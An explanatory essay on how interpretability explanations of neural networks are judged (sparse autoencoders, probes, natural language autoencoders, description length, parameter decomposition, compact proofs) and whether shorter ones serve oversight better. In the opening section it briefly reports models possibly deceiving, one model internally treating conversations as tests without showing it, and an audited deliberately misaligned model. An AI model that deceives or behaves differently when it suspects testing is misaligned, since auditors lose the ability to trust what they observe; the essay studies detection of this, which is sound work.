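# Whether shorter explanations of neural networks are more trustworthy for oversight

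## Four ways to judge an explanation of a network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. Training sets the numbers that make up a network, and no programmer writes down what its parts do. Researchers work that out afterwards and record it as an explanation, which may be a label for one part of the network, a description of its internal state in English, or a short program that imitates some of its behavior. One reason to want explanations is oversight. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* noted in 2023 that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Developers have since begun to look inside models before releasing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,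 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They found signs that the model sometimes internally represented a conversation as a test without showing this in its answers.

Plausible explanations can conflict, so an auditor needs some way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model with seemingly valid but incompatible mechanisms. Researchers mostly judge explanations by how short they are, how accurately someone could rebuild the network's internal state from them, how readable they are, and how much they help an auditor catch misbehavior.

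### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation, so a passage of 128 tokens produces about 1.2 million numbers. Anyone who has the model can print all of these numbers exactly, but the printout is of no use to a reader who wants to know whether the model is treating the passage as a test.

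The obvious place to start is the single neuron, a unit whose output is one number. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked at the 512 neurons of a small one-layer language model and found them hard to read. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such mixtures was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the thing to look for is a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across many neurons), and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It works like this:

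1. An encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each of several thousand features. A step called ReLU sets every negative strength to zero, and in a well-trained SAE most strengths end up there.
2. The dictionary holds one direction per feature. Each direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself.
3. A decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results together with a constant, and so produces a rebuilt activation *x̂*.
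4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary, over millions or billions of activations, to make a loss as small as possible.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form of that loss, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the feature strengths:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

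Researchers usually report L0, the average number of features active at once. During training, they penalize the features' total strength instead, because L0 is a count that jumps between whole numbers, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

The SAE doesn't produce words, so a person or a language model has to read the texts on which a feature fires and write a label. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features fired mainly on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron in the model served the same function.

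Several research groups have recently disputed the premise that neurons are unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) in one open model have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. If these results hold up, researchers may not need to train a dictionary first.

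An auditor would still have too much to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons per layer for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

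A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that detects one property the researcher picks in advance. To build a probe for dishonesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest answers, records the model's activation on each, and fits one weight per entry of the activation so that the weighted sum is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones. The researcher then uses the same weights to score new activations. Probes need labeled examples, but the labels improve accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen without labels usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained with them. However, a probe for dishonesty would not detect a model that is honest but dangerous in some other way. An SAE, or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses a pair of language models to turn activations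 into text and back, can in principle reveal things nobody thought to look for.

### How researchers measure each criterion

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defines the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to send it to someone else. For an SAE, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. Sending one GPT-2 activation directly, as 768 numbers at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Sending it through an SAE with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average, takes 1,405 bits. This somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, because the receiver can rebuild the activation only approximately. The dictionary must also be sent, but only once, so it adds few bits per activation when there are many activations.

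"Short" can mean other things too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish conciseness (description length in bits), parsimony (the number of things an explanation mentions), and complexity (the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation). These measures may rank the same explanations differently. L0 measures parsimony, so a low L0 only roughly indicates a low number of bits.

For reconstruction fidelity the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

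FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x̄* is the average activation over a large body of text. Suppose the average squared distance is 2.0 between activations and *x̄*, and 0.5 between activations and their rebuilt versions. Then FVE is 1 − 0.5/2.0, or 0.75. Perfect rebuilding gives 1, always guessing *x̄* gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score. The GPT-2 SAE above reaches 0.93, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs.

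FVE treats every part of an activation alike, whether or not the network uses it. A related test replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one while the network runs and measures how much worse the predictions get. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the SAE with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

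Readability is harder to measure, and the most direct way is to ask a person. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score neurons and features without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14, with higher scores for a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted the evidence. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator could not form any hypothesis. The gap is large, but it comes from a single annotator, who was also one of the paper's authors, scoring 162 features and neurons in total.

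Automated scoring replaces scarce readers with language models. One language model is given texts on which a feature fires and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will fire in new texts. If the predictions are good, the label counts as readable. OpenAI ran this procedure with GPT-4 on all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later put the cost of labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

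Scores from different groups can't be compared directly, because they are computed differently. OpenAI's procedure tests predictions of how strongly a neuron fires. The version in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, tests only yes-or-no predictions of whether it fires on each text and reports the share that are correct. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.839 on that version for one widely used SAE, and finds that two SAEs must differ by about 0.016 before a single run can separate them reliably. Scores also depend on the comparison texts. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given their neuron descriptions can predict firing with 95% accuracy when the comparison texts are random. That is a fairly easy test, because a vague label like "legal writing" would do well even if the neuron fires only on bankruptcy filings.

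A high score means that a language model can use the label to predict firing on texts like those in the test. OpenAI cautioned that such a label may only describe a correlation and could do very poorly on unusual text. But an auditor might want to rely on the label for unusual text.

The remaining criterion is usefulness, which researchers measure as uplift: how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with an NLA found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving problems directly, with empirical feedback as the measure of progress. This effectively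 puts usefulness ahead of the other criteria. Uplift is harder to measure than FVE, because it requires a task, an investigator and a known right answer rather than only a batch of activations.

### What makes an explanation trustworthy

An explanation is trustworthy for oversight if an auditor who relies on it makes fewer errors than they would without it. Errors include both missing misbehavior and raising an alarm over a model that has not misbehaved.

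An experiment that measures uplift only by discoveries ignores false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 models misbehave. Without a tool, an auditor catches 5 of the 10 and wrongly accuses 5 of the other 90, which makes 10 errors. With a tool, the auditor catches 8 and wrongly accuses 20, which makes 22 errors. The tool is a clear success if only discoveries count. Whether a developer should want it depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and missing one sabotaging model may well be worse than a dozen wasted investigations. But if alarms are mostly false, people stop acting on them, so an experiment that doesn't count false alarms cannot establish that a tool is trustworthy in this sense.

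None of the four criteria directly measures whether an explanation is true of the network, which researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with reconstruction fidelity, but an explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a bank's model processes a loan application, and one of its activations represents that the applicant has overstated their income. A writing tool describes this activation as "a recipe for lemon cake", and uses that phrase only and always when the model represents overstated income. A rebuilding tool, trained together with the writing tool, has learned to turn the phrase back into almost exactly the right activation. FVE is close to 1 even though the explanation is false. The phrase "the applicant has overstated their income" would be faithful, but the rebuilding tool might reconstruct the activation poorly from it, both because the phrase was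 absent from its training and because the activation also carries information about grammar, position and much else.

Something close to this happens with real tools. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA that began its training by producing implausible claims finished with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that the training objective does not force the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Yet the reconstruction score remains the main criterion that users of these tools apply, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

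Researchers can test some claims for faithfulness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes two such tests for a neuron's label. An observational test checks whether the neuron fires on all and only the texts that the label picks out. An intervention test changes the neuron's output and checks whether the neuron carries the concept to the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues intervened in a similar way on their Arabic feature, and switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. A label could pass the observational test but fail the intervention test if the neuron tracks a concept that the network never uses.

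There is usually no known correct explanation of a whole activation to compare against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they cannot check a reading like "the model suspects a test" against the truth, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. Similarly, Chanin says that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the field relies on proxies to evaluate SAEs.

### Why the criteria might agree

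Researchers rely on proxies largely for a practical reason. Training requires a quantity that a computer can calculate millions of times and that responds smoothly to small changes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey point out that readability ratings from people or language models do not meet these requirements, so researchers use sparsity as a stand-in. Uplift is even less practical to train on, because measuring it once takes a whole investigation. Researchers therefore train on reconstruction and sparsity and hope that the resulting explanations will also be readable and useful.

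It is reasonable to hope that shorter explanations will be more trustworthy. If a network has many concepts but uses only a few of them on any given input, a short and accurate recoding of its activations should tend to find those concepts. An auditor would then have only a few items to read, each with one meaning, and should catch more problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that compression and comprehension are closely linked, because a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting regularities in them. Finding a regularity gives both a shorter description and a better understanding.

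Each of these steps could fail. *SAEBench* (2025) warns that maximizing reconstruction might reduce readability, so it scores the two separately. And one of the earliest attempts to choose between SAEs by description length went badly. Bricken and colleagues looked for an information-based measure by which the best SAE would minimize the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. The total did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed. SAEs with hundreds of features active at once could score better than much sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. The team went back to inspecting features by hand, alongside reconstruction loss, counts of how often features fire, and toy models in which they already knew the right answer.

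## Choosing explanations by the length of their code

Bricken and colleagues gave up on combining accuracy and length into a single total. A year later, Ayonrinde and colleagues returned to the idea with a method in which the researcher first sets a tolerance for error, then picks the SAE with the shortest code among those within it. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

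### An SAE as a two-part code

When a sender transmits activations through an SAE, the cost has two parts, one paid for every activation and one paid only once:

description length = bits for the feature strengths + bits for the decoder

For each active feature, the sender has to give its strength, which takes *B* bits, and say which of the *D* features in the dictionary it is, which takes log₂ *D* bits. This gives an upper bound on the first part:

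bits per activation ≲ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

The 1,405 bits for the GPT-2 SAE follow from its L0 of 65 and its *D* of 25,000. Strengths are never negative, so dropping the sign reduces each from 8 bits to 7. Identifying each active feature takes about 14.6 more bits (log₂ 25,000). Each activation therefore takes 65 × 21.6 bits, two thirds of which identify the features. The dictionary holds 19.2 million numbers, about 134 million bits at the same precision, so the SAE and its dictionary together take fewer bits than raw activations only after roughly 34,000 tokens.

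The bound is fairly loose because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the features, which carries no information. A code that leaves out the order needs about 1,100 bits.

Lowering L0 usually means raising *D*, because an SAE with fewer active features needs a larger dictionary to stay equally accurate. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the extreme with a dictionary that has one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so *D* is 50,257 to the power of 128, and L0 is 1. They print a description length of 13,993 bits per token, but this looks like an arithmetic slip. Their formula adds 7 to log₂ *D*, which is about 1,999, and so gives about 2,006, but 13,993 is 7 times 1,999. The SAE's description is still shorter, by 30% rather than 90%. The SAE is also less accurate than the giant dictionary, which is exact, so the corrected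 comparison is much less decisive than the printed one.

A better argument against the giant dictionary is that the sender must transmit the dictionary too. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible passages. For a billion activations, a dictionary with one entry each would take about 37 bits per activation by the same formula, far fewer than the SAE needs. But each entry is itself a raw activation of 5,376 bits, so the total is slightly larger than if the activations were sent directly. Researchers can ignore the size of the decoder only if the decoder stops growing as the data grows.

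### Features that make sense one at a time

A short code may be useless for understanding a network. The sender could transmit GPT-2's input text at under 16 bits per token, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could run the model on that text to recover every activation exactly. This code is about 90 times shorter than the SAE's, but the receiver would learn nothing from it about how the network works.

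Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the active features, and *e* is the explanation, then

*e*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) ≈ *e*(*z*₁) + *e*(*z*₂) + …

The explanations of separate features must add up, so that a reader who understands each feature separately understands them all together. For explanations in English, adding means putting the words side by side, so "French" and "legal contract" make "French legal contract". The argument for this requirement is that a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. An SAE meets the requirement because its decoder just adds up one direction per active feature. GPT-2 used as a decoder doesn't, because the effect of one token depends on the others.

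Ayonrinde and colleagues also say that additivity lets a researcher change one feature and understand the effect without knowing about the others. The change alters the decoder's output by a known amount, but the network's later layers are not additive, so the effect on the model's behavior might still depend on what else is active.

Additivity isn't enough to make a code readable either. Ayonrinde and colleagues count raw activations as additive, but also use them as their example of a code too entangled to interpret. Choosing codes by description length therefore has to rule out the unreadable ones, and whether it can is an empirical question.

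### Digits, strokes and fragments

Their test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels to reach the same mean squared error, 0.0150. They then rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, which changed the error by about 0.0001, and computed the code length from how often each feature took each value.

SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features had long codes because the sender had to transmit many feature strengths. Their features were small fragments of digits. SAEs with large dictionaries and few active features also had long codes, because identifying each active feature took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits memorized from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features were longer line segments, like pen strokes, that several digits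 could share.

Most people would choose strokes too, which is a fairly small point in favor of MDL. It is small because the SAEs compressed pictures rather than a network's activations, and because the researchers judged strokes more interpretable by looking at a sample of features, without scores from readers or any task. The experiment shows that code length can rule out two bad extremes, one of which (the memorized digits) a preference for sparsity would favor. It provides little evidence about whether code length can rank two reasonable SAEs for a language model, which is where Bricken and colleagues had trouble.

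### Sparser is not always shorter

Larger SAEs tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Sometimes the narrow features mark a real distinction. But Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, which seems wasteful.

Ayonrinde and colleagues study this with two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. An SAE could have one entry for A and one for B, and use both when both are present. Or it could have three entries that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both versions rebuild the activation equally well. If an entry fires with probability *p*, the average cost of sending whether it fired is its entropy:

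*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. The costs depend on how often they occur together:

| A and B together | Entries | L0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the time | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of the time | three, exclusive | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of the time | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of the time | three, exclusive | 0.11 | 0.598 |

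Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so a researcher who selects for sparsity will always split. A researcher who selects for code length will split only if A and B occur together more than about 2.5% of the time. At 1%, A and B are statistically independent, and sending the third entry adds more to the code length than it saves. At 9%, they nearly always appear together, so treating the combination as its own concept is reasonable, though an auditor may care most about the rare case where A appears alone.

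Minimizing code length and maximizing sparsity also favor different explanations when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. An ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which never fire together, giving an L0 of 0.20 and a code length of 0.896 bits. A hierarchical code instead records whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This shortens the code to 0.884 bits but raises L0 to 0.25, because both entries fire for a bird. The difference in length is small in this example, but the hierarchical code is never longer than the ordinary one, and never sparser. It also seems closer to how people organize these concepts.

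So L0 and description length can rank explanations differently, and in these toy cases the ranking by description length is more sensible. But description length is harder to use. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it only to choose among SAEs that are already trained, so a researcher has to train many SAEs to pick one. They suggest adding the entropy to the training loss, but leave this to future work.

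### Compressing the weights instead

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and the weights are what produces them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for a short description of the weights. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and split it into components, each a list of the same length. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components with three losses:

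1. The components should add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference.
2. Only a few components should be necessary for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, keeps the top *k*, runs the network with only those, and penalizes any difference from the original output.
3. Each component should be simple. The method penalizes components that spread over many layers or have high rank, where rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix reads from and writes to.

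Braun and colleagues call the first property faithfulness. It is weaker than the faithfulness discussed in the previous section, because components could add up to the right weights without matching anything the network does.

They tested the method on tiny networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. One network passes five inputs through a layer of two numbers and then recovers them, so it has to store the inputs in superposition. The method found one component per input. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second one. The method needed a lot of compute, because every component is as large as the whole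 network, and it was very sensitive to settings such as *k*.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, fixed much of this. They split each weight matrix into rank-one parts, which read from one direction and write to one direction and are cheap to store. A small trained network predicts each part's causal importance *g* for a given input, from 0 (the network doesn't need this part) to 1 (it does). The method then multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1 and runs the network. Its loss has four terms:

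loss = mismatch with the weights + β₁ × output error with random multipliers in all layers + β₂ × output error with random multipliers in one layer at a time + β₃ × sum of |*g*|ᵖ

The last term pushes every importance towards zero. If the method wrongly marks a part as unnecessary, the random multipliers will eventually damage the output, and the middle terms will push that part's importance back up. On the squeezing network and a larger version of it, the parts' directions were correct to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%.

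The two methods gave different answers for one matrix in the network that computes 100 functions. The earlier method divided the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The later one found 50 rank-one parts that nearly always act together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier answer was wrong because *k* was poorly chosen, though they say they were initially unsure which answer to expect. Their reasons for preferring the new answer are sensible (e.g. it matches the network's computations more closely), but the method under test therefore helped to settle what the right answer was. When they set β₃ too high, their own method also broke the matrix into roughly one part per function and the output error rose, so pressing too hard for few active parts can evidently create structure that isn't in the network.

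### Taking apart a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random multipliers rarely include the most damaging combination, so this version also searches for multipliers that make the output as bad as possible. It penalizes parts that the network needs very often, to discourage one part from doing several unrelated jobs.

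The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 parts in use, and the network needed an average of 205 of them for each token. With every part switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the parts marked as important, it was 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training, so the short description loses quite a lot. The description was also only partly robust to attack. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad multipliers and 40.2 after 320.

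The results on feature splitting were better. When the researchers varied the number of available parts over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared these results with those for transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

Weight decomposition can't avoid splitting solely because extra components would make the sum wrong, which was the reason Braun and colleagues had given. The 2026 paper describes a decomposition with one component for every input, each able to reproduce the network's output on that input, plus a remainder that corrects the sum. This is another lookup table, with perfect reconstruction and one active component at a time. It fails the requirement that the output stay the same when unneeded components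 are switched back on in any combination.

The evidence on readability is closer to a tie. The researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The parts did about as well as standard transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The decomposition achieved a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objective.

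The researchers also ran one test of practical use, in which they edited a single part by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning with only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked, so the test is at best weak evidence that a shorter description of the weights makes people more effective.

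### A short explanation that works for the wrong reasons

The most informative result in the 2026 paper concerns a single prediction, in which the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word after "The princess lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her" with everything else switched off, and found a set of six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two detect the verb and suggest that a pronoun may follow.

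This explanation does well on several of the criteria. It is short and easy to read, it transfers to "The lady lost", and its six parts alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when the researchers searched for the worst setting of the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the probability fell below 0.0005. Many of those parts do matter, partly because the model has to suppress other words it might have predicted. When the researchers required robustness from the start, they needed 150 parts, and the same kind of search then left the probability at 0.443.

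The six parts play a real role in the original model. Nearly the same ones have the most influence in the 150-part explanation, and removing one of them from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". An auditor could use the short explanation to find out correctly whether the model uses the princess's gender, but would be badly wrong to treat it as a list of everything that matters. Its high score on the prediction would not reveal the mistake.

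A second case shows how this could mislead someone. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the second layer's attention step, which moves information between words, cuts this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same output within a 158-part explanation. When they switched off all the parts the explanation didn't list, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the attention step were irrelevant. It fell to 0.021 only when they set the unlisted parts adversarially.

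It isn't clear how severe such a test should be. A network has many unused parts that each add a little noise, and a strong enough adversary can line the noise up and break the output, even if most people would accept the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest requiring robustness only to changes that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model. That seems reasonable for editing, but an auditor may not know in advance which changes will matter.

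### Short descriptions of what, and for whom

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers who look for short descriptions compress different things. SAEs compress activations, while the method Bushnaq and colleagues use compresses the weights that the network needs on each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn inputs into outputs, and short descriptions of activations or weights are only proxies for that.

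Even in a trivial case, short descriptions of a network's activations, weights and computation can differ. One of the 2025 toy networks compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers and then passes them through a layer that copies its input unchanged. A sparse dictionary for the activations would need 40 entries, one per input. The copying layer's weights decompose into ten rank-one parts, nearly all of which are necessary on every input. The layer's computation is simply to copy its input. Each of these descriptions is good for its own purpose, and an auditor might need any of them. A description of the activations may be enough to tell whether a model has recognized a test, but the auditor needs a description of the computation to tell what the model does differently once it has.

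Length also depends on who receives the description. To group rank-one parts into larger components, the 2026 paper minimizes this cost:

cost = sum over components of *s* × (log₂ *k* + α*r*)

Here *s* is how often the component is needed, *k* is the number of components and *r* is the component's rank. The log₂ *k* term is the description length for someone who already has the full dictionary and needs only the name of each active component. The α*r* term is for someone who sees one input in isolation and needs the component itself. Suppose there are 10,000 components, and two rank-one parts are needed equally often. If each is needed in 90% of the cases where the other is, merging them shortens the description when α is below about 60. If they overlap in only half of the cases, the threshold is about 6.6. With α set to 20, the first pair would become one mechanism and the second would stay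 two, but a different α could reverse either result. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and mostly worked with the unmerged parts.

None of this measures how simple a computation is. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their penalties on rank and frequency as stand-ins and consider a principled measure an open problem. They also note that their diagrams of the princess and bracket predictions show how strongly parts influence one another but not what function connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the diagrams. Surprise accounting instead scores an explanation by adding its length to how surprising the network's behavior remains to someone who has the explanation.

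## Proof length and surprise as measures of understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed surprise accounting alongside work on formal proofs about small networks. Those proofs are probably the best evidence that shorter explanations are more trustworthy. A researcher who understands how a network works can prove something about its behavior without checking every input, and a better understanding leaves less to check.

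### Proving that a small model finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers could confirm this by running each model on all 17 million possible inputs, which would be impossible for a real language model, so they looked for shorter proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a given figure.

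Each proof has two parts. A program reads the model's weights and returns a figure, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any model with this architecture, the figure never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The explanation of the model only helps the researchers choose a good program. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a lower figure, but the guarantee still holds. This is very useful for oversight, because a bad explanation can make an auditor too cautious but never too confident. However, the researchers must formally define the behavior they want to prove something about, which is easy for "finds the largest number" and much harder for "doesn't deceive anyone".

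The models all work in about the same way. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number that is one less, and the model copies the numbers with high weight into its answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. These are some of the main ones, with bounds averaged over the 151 models:

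| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Free parameters left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Group the small numbers and simplify attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

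The last column measures how much the researchers don't understand. It counts the values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behavior, assuming the structure used in the proof is right.

The 95.3% proof uses the fact that the model's answer comes from a weighted average of what each number contributes. To show that the model is right about 12, 7, 40, 25, the proof only has to check inputs made from 40 (the largest), 25 (the last) and at most one of the others. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The 70.2% proof also uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the researchers can replace each of them with whichever one would do the most to make the model wrong.

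The averaging trick is good evidence that understanding matters separately from length. A short proof often has to find the worst case of a sum by finding the worst case of each term, and the two worst cases may require different values for the same number. The researchers know from their explanation which terms barely vary, so they can move the average of such a term into the other one, and the remaining inconsistency has little effect. This doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation. They also found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the simplified picture of attention more closely.

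The link between proof length and understanding is weaker among the short proofs. Simplifying attention halves the number of free parameters but takes slightly more operations, so the overall correlation depends heavily on the large gap between checking everything and using any explanation. A shorter proof is also better only if its bound is equally tight, since the shortest proof of all shows only that the model is at least 0% accurate.

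The main obstacle is that errors accumulate. Attention in these models depends on a product of several matrices, each close to something much simpler. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one, each error was small, but a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors don't build up across a network. If so, the problem will get worse with depth. Bushnaq and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they searched for the most damaging setting of the parts that their explanations left out.

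### Two explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs have also helped settle a disagreement about networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the network has to output.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, explained such networks through representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. According to this explanation, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and picks the answer whose matrix matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, argued that the network instead uses cosets, sets of related rearrangements such as all those that move the second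 object to the fourth place. A neuron fires only when the combined rearrangement is outside its set, and it then raises the scores of answers outside the set.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined 100 networks trained on the 120 rearrangements and found structure that both teams had missed. In their explanation, a network uses a small set of vectors that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves (in the simplest case, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions), and has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. If a network fits this description exactly, the right answer beats the wrong ones by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a single run is enough to check them all. The proof then works as follows:

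1. Build an idealized network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find the margin.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized network's scores for each pair of inputs.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must be right about all of these.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It proved that accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave a bound of 0% for about half. A proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

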